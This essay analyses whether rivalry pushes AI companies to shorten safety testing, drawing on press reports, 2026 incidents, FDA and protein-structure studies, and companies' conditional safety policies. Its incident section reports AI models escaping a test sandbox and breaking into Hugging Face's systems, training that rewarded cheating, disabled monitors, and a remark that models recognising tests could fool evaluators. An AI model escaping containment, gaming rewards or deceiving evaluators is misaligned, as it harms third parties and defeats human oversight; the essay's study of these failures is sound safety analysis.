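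Timnit Gebru, a former head of Google's ethical AI team whom the company forced out in 2020, doubted that Google's earlier caution had much to do with ethics. She thought it had lacked a business reason to risk its reputation. If she is right, ChatGPT gave Google more to lose by waiting, rather than making it care less about safety. Rivals cause corner-cutting in the same way in the race models.

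Reuters reported in November 2026, citing five people familiar with OpenAI, that employees had raised concerns before the launch of ChatGPT, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

### From six months of testing to a few days

Testers had up to six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. A year later, they had one week with its successor, GPT-4o. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that some safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. "We basically failed at the process," one person said. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

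OpenAI confirmed that the tests took a single week. A member of the team that ran them said a week was enough, though the timing had been "squeezed". In April the team and company leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed and had human evaluators in several cities ready to start as soon as the model arrived. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners", had held back some features for more safety work and would allow more time in future.

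By this account, the team worked hard to make a short test as good as possible, but the team member also said, "Let's not do it again." This suggests that the team would have chosen a longer test if they had set the launch date. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing suggests rivalry with Google, but it does not show that OpenAI feared anyone's dominance.

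The promised extra time doesn't seem to have lasted. In April 2025, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter. The model awaiting release was o3, which reasons at length before answering. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," said one tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI released o3 within a week of the report. METR, one of the outside groups, wrote at the time that its tests of o3 were relatively short and used only simple supporting software, and that more effort might reveal greater abilities.

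The drop in testing time from six months to a few days makes the cut look larger than it was. GPT-4 was much more capable than OpenAI's earlier models, so its testers had more to find out, and the time each outside group has with a model isn't the same as the total time spent testing it. But the length of testing still seems to matter. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a person familiar with the testing who said that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. Testers with a week would have missed them unless they worked about eight times as fast or already knew where to look.

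### How a fixed launch date reduces safety work

Testing is vulnerable to deadlines because it comes near the end of development. Nobody can fully test an unfinished model, so if training runs late and the launch date doesn't change, testers have less time. This can happen even if no manager decides that safety matters less.

Companies can save time by starting testing on an unfinished version of the model, called a checkpoint. Later training may then add an ability or unwanted behavior that the testers never see. A former OpenAI technical employee called relying on checkpoints bad practice, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI says the checkpoints it tests are nearly identical to the final models.

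A company can also drop its most demanding tests. A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon may still be able to help someone who steals it or gets around its refusals. Testers can estimate this danger by training a copy of the model on specialised biological data and measuring what it can then do, which takes custom data, computing power and outside experts. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the Financial Times found that it had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for instance, gave results for the older GPT-4o on a biological task after extra training, but no such results for newer models.

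Finally, the people who find a problem often can't stop a launch. Google reviewers recommended blocking Bard, but their own manager could remove that recommendation. Two Google employees said most ethics reviews there were voluntary. At OpenAI, a group of safety advisers received the GPT-4o test results, but its role was to advise leaders. The testing team had warned the group that it would have little time to study the results. Staff can also learn to keep quiet. A former Google employee said working on fairness had hurt their performance review because managers saw it as a distraction from "real work".

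OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o dealt with part of this problem. With a tested older version ready, the company could keep its launch date even if the new model failed testing. The plan couldn't help with dangers that a one-week test was too short to find.

Companies have also released models before publishing their safety test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its system card about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by calling the first release experimental, a word it had also used for Bard. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card and published one about six weeks later. A safety researcher at Anthropic called the omission reckless. Dan Hendrycks, an xAI adviser who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

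Writing up finished tests takes little time compared with running them. When a company publishes a system card weeks after releasing a model, the delay suggests that either the tests weren't finished at launch or nobody in charge thought the report was urgent, though it doesn't prove that the company skipped tests. Until the card appears, outsiders can't tell whether the tests were finished, and the public is already using the model.

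### The incidents of 2026

The most serious known failures of 2026 happened during safety tests. In July, while OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, the models escaped from an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it hadn't applied the safeguards it uses for released models to these tests. It also had monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running them on these tests. Its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

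An internal OpenAI team had noticed some of the misbehaviour in late May. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted the tests without understanding what the models had been doing. The company now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

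The most direct evidence of haste is a New York Times report, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. According to the report, two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the break-in to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and recognises "a need to move faster" on security.

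The emails are strong evidence that OpenAI put a release schedule ahead of a safety concern about the same weakness that later let the models operate unseen. They are weaker evidence that haste caused the break-in, because the model that did most of the damage was for research and OpenAI never meant to release it, so no launch date depended on it. In its own account, OpenAI blames training that rewarded cheating, gaps in monitoring and a slow response to warnings, and doesn't mention a deadline.

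Rivalry may still have contributed by setting the general pace. Joshua Saxe, a security executive at another company, told the New York Times that OpenAI had "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". A safety employee who resigned from OpenAI that autumn argued that its fast-paced culture made failures more likely, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed for stock market listings in June. That gave both a reason to impress investors, but the timing alone doesn't show that either neglected its tests as a result.

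After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its records and found that its models had also broken into outside systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests and accidentally left them connected to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on one layer of defence when it needed several. That spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, but the effort missed the tests, especially those run by outsiders. Anthropic first reported three incidents, then found a fourth, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

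Anthropic also describes safety work falling behind development. By the spring of 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them, and some of the tasks rewarded models for cheating. It thinks such flaws may have contributed to the incidents. In April it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for repair. It accepted this slowdown months before it had to explain itself publicly.

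From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on about 133 million chats between its contractors and its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Without evidence of a deadline, this looks more like an oversight than corner-cutting, since large organisations overlook things even when they aren't racing.

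By the end of August both companies had tightened their monitoring and paused some of their work, and Anthropic had resumed much of what it had paused. Anthropic then gave METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. On 2 November OpenAI announced that outside researchers would join a new effort to improve its security, as EconoTimes reported.

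### Whether faster tests are worse tests

The companies' best reply to the figures on testing time is that the length of testing is a poor measure of safety. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had automated many of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and can be reused, whereas the people who tested GPT-4 had to work out many of their methods as they went. A week of testing in 2025 may therefore have covered much of what took months in 2022.

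Automation only speeds up tests that somebody has already thought of. In its later analysis of the incidents, Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no permitted solution. Another month of the existing tests would probably have found nothing, though a month spent inventing new tests might have revealed the problem.

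A second defence is that a new model often differs little from one the company has already tested, so repeating every test would waste time. This is reasonable for a minor update, but the incidents show that one model's test results can be a poor guide to a related model's behaviour. Anthropic had seen milder recklessness in earlier models and described it in those models' system cards. When the company recreated parts of one incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models misbehaved about 30% of the time.

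Companies also argue that they learn more from releasing a product gradually than from testing it in private. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi said in February 2023, as quoted in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. OpenAI had collected public feedback on its language models for two years before the rush that followed ChatGPT, and Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, thought this gave it a real advantage over Google and Meta. A limited release can also expose a problem while few people depend on the product.

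Bing's chatbot supports this argument, because users found its strange behaviour within days and Microsoft could reduce it by limiting the length of conversations. But fixing problems after release works only when failures are frequent, easy to notice and possible to undo, and it does nothing about dangers that arise before release. In July 2026, Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on it four days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

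## Measuring whether rivalry causes the cuts

Showing that rivalry made a company cut its tests would require knowing how long the company would have tested the same model with no rival close, which nobody can observe. The nearest substitute is to compare otherwise similar launches that differ in how close a rival was. That requires good records of the safety work behind each launch and of the dangers it missed. Outsiders have scattered figures on the amount of safety work and hardly any on what the missing work would have found.

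### Testing time, computing power and staff

Testing time per model looks like the most direct measure of cuts to safety work, but it is hard to interpret. At OpenAI it fell from up to six months for GPT-4 to a few days for o3 two years later. In those years, though, the company automated many of its tests and released models more often. A company that tests one model a year for 60 days spends as many days testing as one that tests six models for 10 days each. The published figures also come mostly from leaks about a few launches, and journalists are more likely to hear about a rushed test than an uneventful one.

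The share of computing power that goes to safety is harder to explain away, because better tools don't change whether a company kept its promise. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

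This is good evidence that OpenAI put something else ahead of alignment research, but not that it did so because of the race. ChatGPT's customers needed chips too, and a company with that many customers and no rivals might also have refused to give those chips to alignment researchers. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed stock of chips. If OpenAI's computing power had then grown tenfold, those chips would have made up only 2% of the total.

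The share of staff working on safety depends on which jobs count as safety work, since some of that work also improves the product. A rising share doesn't guarantee better protection. The engineers Anthropic moved to security and related work in 2026 still missed the flaws in its hacking tests.

### Grades, resignations and expert opinion

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month AI pause, asks outside experts to grade AI companies' safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the best grade was a C+, given to Anthropic and OpenAI. Competition might explain the mediocre grades, but so might inexperience or strict grading. The experts rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a company can gain marks by publishing a plan it later ignores. The institute has also changed its criteria between editions, which makes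 grades hard to compare over time. Every company in the index has close rivals, so the grades can't show how a company without rivals would behave.

Staff who resign can describe decisions that no index would capture. When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But people who are content with their employer's safety work seldom resign publicly, and many who are unhappy keep quiet. Until the practice became public in May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The number of public resignations is therefore a poor measure of whether safety work is getting better or worse. Testimony is much more useful as evidence about a particular decision, especially when emails from the time support it, as they reportedly do for the warnings about monitoring at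 OpenAI.

Expert surveys cover the whole industry, but they measure opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their own.

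One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", which meant AI developers or states racing for advantage and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5, with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing, by 2030, a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They thought practical, cost-effective precautions would lower the chance to 7%, one of the largest falls for any risk.

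The definition the experts rated already assumed that competition makes companies less safe, so their ratings do not test whether it does. The definition also covered racing for "strategic or economic advantage", which does not separate dominance from profit. The panel was not independent of the people who study AI races. Many of the paper's co-authors took part as experts, and the co-authors include Han, who helped develop the repeated race model, and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who has warned about race rhetoric since 2018.

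The percentages deserve even less weight. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for a much worse catastrophe, such as one that kills 800 million people. When all the experts chose their three most concerning risks, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often. Many may see racing as a cause of other harms, since they often mentioned race pressure to explain why they rated other risks as severe.

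### Scientists who race to publish

Economists have found a better way to measure the effect of rivalry in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, and teams usually can't see how far along their rivals are. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used a public database with objective quality measures for every structure, such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect. There is no comparable database for the safety of AI models.

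They first estimated how important each protein would have looked before anyone began work on it, using facts such as its type and how many papers already mentioned it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of estimated importance with proteins at the 10th. Scientists finished the structures of the more promising proteins more than two months faster, but those structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would make an average structure worse than about three quarters of the others.

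Important proteins may be harder to study, so Hill and Stein adjusted for complexity, which barely changed the result. In an earlier draft, Hill and Stein (2024) also compared human proteins, which attract more competition, with those of other organisms. The human structures were slightly less complex on average, yet their quality was more than 0.2 standard deviations lower.

The most convincing check uses scientists who had less reason to race. Federally funded structural genomics groups were assigned to cover a wide variety of proteins, and only about 20% of their structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. Quality fell less steeply with importance in their work than in other scientists' work. If difficulty explained the poor quality of important structures, the decline should have been just as steep for these groups. Hill and Stein also ran a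 survey experiment in several fields that randomly varied how much competition researchers believed a project faced. Researchers who expected more competition chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

In Hill and Stein's model, scientists rush important projects because those projects attract more rivals. A project's higher value alone doesn't make them rush, since it increases the rewards for both the winner and the loser, and also the gain from careful work. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, raising the payoffs for winning and losing by the same factor leaves the risk unchanged. In Hill and Stein's data, too, important structures were more likely to end up in a race with another team, though only by 4 percentage points. If competition explains the whole drop in quality, fear of rivals who never appeared must have caused much of it.

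The teams were competing for a modest prize. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams beaten to a protein structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish theirs, although the winners received more attention. Careful people evidently cut corners for much less than a decisive strategic advantage, which makes it more plausible that AI companies do so too, but weakens the case that they need the hope of dominance to do it.

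Poor work in structural biology is also easier to fix than an AI disaster would be. Later teams usually made up most of the lost quality, though they generally had to run a new experiment, costing about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### Drug reviewers with a deadline

Research on American drug approvals helps answer a different question, whether fixed deadlines make checks worse. A 1992 law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency had to meet deadlines for nine in ten applications or risk losing tens of millions of dollars. It had six months to review drugs that promised a major improvement and 12 months for the rest. Congress cut the 12-month deadline to 10 months in 1997.

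The average time the FDA took to review a drug fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Like the fall in AI testing times, this isn't evidence of corner-cutting, because an agency with more staff can work faster without being less careful. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, therefore looked at how far into its review the FDA approved each drug.

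They found that approvals piled up just before the deadline. For the most promising drugs, the monthly rate of approval among those still under review was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before the law. When the deadline for other drugs moved from 12 months to 10, approvals in the tenth month jumped. The deadline seems to be the only plausible cause of this pattern.

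Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline also seemed more dangerous. Their odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious safety warning were 3.27 times those of other drugs, and their odds of leaving the market for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers near a deadline had too little time to discuss warnings and agree on how to manage a drug's risks.

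The link between deadlines and drug safety is much less certain than the effect on timing. Reviewers may take longest over drugs that already look doubtful, so these drugs could bunch up before the deadline and cause more safety problems later even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience, but such adjustments can miss what worried the reviewers. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reply that the data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. With corrected data and more adjustments, they found no robust or statistically significant link.

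Carpenter had already corrected a 2008 version of the research. He conceded that the FDA had found mistakes but said the agency's own records contained errors too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that, in the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few of them could change the result considerably.

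The FDA also had no rival. Even if Carpenter and colleagues are right that deadlines reduced safety, researchers would still have to show that competition sets the deadlines at AI companies.

### How to run the test on AI companies

Researchers could compare the testing times of models launched just after a rival's release with those of other models. This is difficult because AI companies now launch models so often. In the autumn of 2026, four companies launched twelve models in six weeks, so nearly every launch came within two weeks of a rival's. Researchers would do better to count only rival releases that overtook the company's own best model.

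The comparison would also have to account for the general fall in testing times. In the following invented example, researchers have data on 40 launches from two years.

| Year | Soon after a rival overtook the company | Other launches |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 launches, 26 days of testing on average | 16 launches, 30 days |
| 2026 | 16 launches, 8 days | 4 launches, 12 days |
| Both years | 20 launches, 11.6 days | 20 launches, 26.4 days |

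When the years are pooled, being overtaken appears to shorten a model's testing by about 15 days, but within each year the difference is only four days. Most of the 15-day gap arises because companies overtook one another more often in 2026, when everyone tested for less time anyway. Ignoring the year would therefore overstate the effect of rivalry almost fourfold.

Even the four days could mislead. A company may hold a fully tested model in reserve and release it as soon as a rival pulls ahead, which would make launches under pressure look careful. Or it may hurry to release before a rival does, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-4o. Researchers could deal with both problems by recording how much testing a company planned before it knew about the rival's release. Suppose companies plan 14 days of testing for every model. They complete 13 when no rival overtakes them during the tests, and 8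 when one unexpectedly does. The surprise then cuts testing by about five days, since one of the six missing days would probably have been lost anyway.

Only the companies have such records, though an investigator with access to their files and staff, as METR had at Anthropic, could collect them. But if testing times typically differ from their average by about 10 days, reliably detecting a true gap of four days would take about 100 launches in each group. At the pace of autumn 2026, the four companies would take about two years to reach that many, and longer if researchers left out minor updates. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", since governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof leave people unprotected in the meantime.

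Shorter tests would not prove that the models were more dangerous, so researchers also need a measure like the quality scores for proteins. An outside team could give every model the same long examination six months after launch and count the serious problems that the company had missed. If hurried models had no more of these problems than others, the companies would have a good case that their faster tests are just as thorough. However, models that recognise tests could fool the outside team too.

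### Telling dominance from profit

Even if a study found that companies test less when a rival overtakes them, their motive could still be ordinary profit. To isolate the effect of the prospect of dominance, researchers would have to compare cases where the money at stake is similar but the chance of lasting dominance differs.

Researchers could compare how companies respond to rivals in different types of AI. A video generator might earn as much as a model that automates AI research, but only the research model could start the feedback loop that might turn a small lead into a decisive one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies cut four days of testing when a rival overtakes them in video and ten days when it overtakes them in automated research. If both models had similar expected revenue and needed similar tests, the extra six days would suggest a motive beyond immediate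 profit. If companies cut four days in both cases, ordinary commercial rivalry would be enough to explain the cuts.

The extra six days would not prove that dominance was the motive, because a company that automates its research can also expect higher profits later. The evidence for that motive would be stronger if the extra cuts appeared mainly at companies whose leaders had privately predicted, before the rival's release, that no one could ever catch up with the first company to automate research. It would be weaker if leaders who expected rivals to catch up within months cut just as much.

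Researchers could test the effect of the prize more directly, and much sooner, by adapting Hill and Stein's survey experiment. They could ask people who decide on launches at AI companies how long they would test a hypothetical model before releasing it. Everyone would read that a rival was two weeks behind and that the winner would earn $50 billion more than the loser. Half, chosen at random, would also read that the winner could permanently dominate all its rivals. If that half chose shorter testing times, it would be evidence that the prospect of dominance matters apart from profit, which is the same in both versions. The laboratory experiments described earlier could not show this.

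Managers who guess the purpose of the survey may give the answer that makes them look responsible. Random assignment would not remove that bias, which might hide a real effect if everybody claimed they would wait. Their answers would be more believable if they matched the same companies' testing records from after a real rival overtook them.

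## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

Several AI companies have put in writing that their safety work depends on what rivals do, though nobody has measured how much rivals change a company's testing. OpenAI once promised to stop competing with a careful rival, and later reserved the right to lower its own safety requirements if a rival was careless. Anthropic gave up a promise to pause because its rivals might not pause.

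### OpenAI's Charter and Preparedness Framework

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details were left to case-by-case agreements, but OpenAI gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. In the basic race model, only a team with low enmity would make such a promise, because the team has to care more about a safe outcome than about who wins.

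OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to qualify. Its founders distrusted Google from the start, and a company can keep this promise in good faith for years without finding a rival that qualifies. But OpenAI later cited the clause, along with a cap on its shareholders' returns, as a way to align its incentives with a good outcome.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left the promise out, according to Euronews (2026). That month Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology so that nobody held the ring. This differs from the Charter's promise to help one careful project finish first. OpenAI's website still carried that promise in June, so it isn't clear whether the company has withdrawn it or only stopped repeating it.

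The Preparedness Framework addresses the opposite case, in which a rival takes less care. It covers biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical", for instance by helping an expert create a highly dangerous new biological weapon, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

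OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a section on "marginal risk" that allows the company to adjust its safeguard requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the adjustment, which must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to prove this. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework objected to this clause.

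Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model neared the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI's new monitoring increased the computing power it needed by about 20%, and a company with careless rivals would be tempted to skip such monitoring. The new version of the framework doesn't seem to have come out by early December, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it will keep the rival clause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety reviews before a model can move from research to internal use and then to release, and acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases.

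### How Anthropic's pause became conditional

Anthropic began with a firmer promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The promise was never quite unconditional, because Anthropic could rewrite the policy, and it warned in earlier versions that it might relax key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

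Some later loosening had nothing to do with rivals. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model added little risk at that level of model capability.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. For example, Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to show that not even a leading state could cause a catastrophe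 by stealing its model. Anthropic itself promises only ambitious research into that level of security.

The remaining commitments to delay are in an appendix on competitors. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they apply in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
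- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Since April the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in any circumstances it thinks appropriate, though this provision does not require it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further, writing that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. He makes no exception there for what rivals do, but Anthropic could abandon a commitment made in an essay more easily than a board-approved policy.

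Google DeepMind and Meta published comparable rules in February 2025. Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework could also depend on rivals, though less directly, because Meta judges whether a model would make a catastrophe possible that existing tools would not. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own made no new catastrophe possible. OpenAI could not make that argument as easily, because it compares its models with the tools available in 2021.

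### The case for yielding to a rival

Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

The strength of this argument depends on the danger. Suppose a rival sells a model that will help anyone break into a power company's network. Criminals will use that model whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI's filters protect few people and mostly annoy its customers. But each company that builds an AI that could escape human control adds a separate risk, which a rival's recklessness doesn't reduce. If two companies each run an independent 5% risk of this, the chance that at least one AI escapes is nearly 10%.

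OpenAI's condition about overall risk, if applied honestly, should rule out relaxing its safeguards in the second case. Anthropic's lead clause has no such condition, and the company's duty to delay ends when it loses its lead. Anthropic does promise to explain publicly whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

Amodei also argues that rivals can push one another towards safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Companies do copy one another's rules. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its safeguards reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework influenced its choice of which dangers to track. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic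 is also racing to superintelligence and leads others to do the same. Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field.

### Two companies that each yield to the other

The usual objection to such clauses is that they don't bind any company once every company has one. Suppose two companies, A and B, are each other's only competitors, and both adopt Anthropic's commitments to delay.

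| Situation | What A must do | What B must do |
|---|---|---|
| A is well ahead | Delay until it can show that it is safe or has lost its lead | Nothing |
| They are level, and neither can show that it is safe | Nothing | Nothing |
| They are level, and only B can show that it is safe | Delay until it is as safe as B | Nothing |
| They are level, and both can show that they are safe | Stay as safe as B | Stay as safe as A |

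When A is well ahead, its duty to delay is limited. If A leads by six months and considers a lead under two months insignificant, it owes at most four months of delay, which B can use to catch up.

When the companies are level and neither is safe, both can keep going without breaking a promise. If only B is safe, it has no duty to stay that way, because A hasn't met the standard. If B relaxes before A meets it, A's duty disappears too. The objection is right about races that start with at least one company unsafe. But if both companies are already safe and can prove it, neither may fall behind the other on safety, and each promise helps keep the other in force. An unconditional promise by A alone would not give B that reason to stay safe.

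OpenAI's clause could fail in a different way, because a company knows more about its own precautions than about its rival's. If two companies measured safeguards in the same way, they couldn't keep undercutting each other, since they can't each be more protective than the other. But suppose A and B both test for ten weeks, and each notices only 80% of the other's testing. A thinks B tests for eight weeks, so it cuts its own tests to just over eight. B notices about six and a half of those weeks and cuts to slightly more than that. After one more cut each, A tests for about five weeks and B for about four, and each believes it is the more careful company.

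OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation and its condition about overall risk should each prevent this. But confirmation is difficult when companies hide their best models and measure danger differently. For example, a speed-up that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research could fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold can be met when AI doubles the overall pace of AI progress, while OpenAI's requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months.

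### Whether anyone has used the clauses

No company appears to have publicly invoked any of these clauses. OpenAI has not named a project it would stop competing with, and it would have to announce any use of its marginal-risk clause. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause because it expected careless rivals to take advantage, though none had yet done so.

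Anthropic's lead clause was nearly tested in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, which its policy uses to define a "highly capable" model. Anthropic based this decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and doesn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed it, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

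Even so, neither commitment to delay seems likely to apply. OpenAI was about level with Anthropic, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. After that year's break-ins, it could hardly have strong evidence that every competitor had catastrophic risk under control either. According to Zinner, Anthropic is still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is considering changing the policy again, to keep the development of its models under human control.

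Companies can still pause training when no clause requires it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in 2026, even though this hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

### Laws that bind every company

A law can remove the problem of who goes first. If companies A and B both had to test for ten weeks, neither would fall behind the other by testing, and neither could use the other's carelessness to justify skipping the tests. In Gan's model, the companies would offset some of the extra safety by going faster unless the law also limited their speed.

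The European Union's AI Act comes closest to such a rule. Companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU must test them, reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue, which would be about $1.6 billion for Anthropic in 2026. But the Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which lobbying can weaken. Fortune reported that some members of the European Parliament complained in April 2025 that a draft had made testing for disinformation voluntary.

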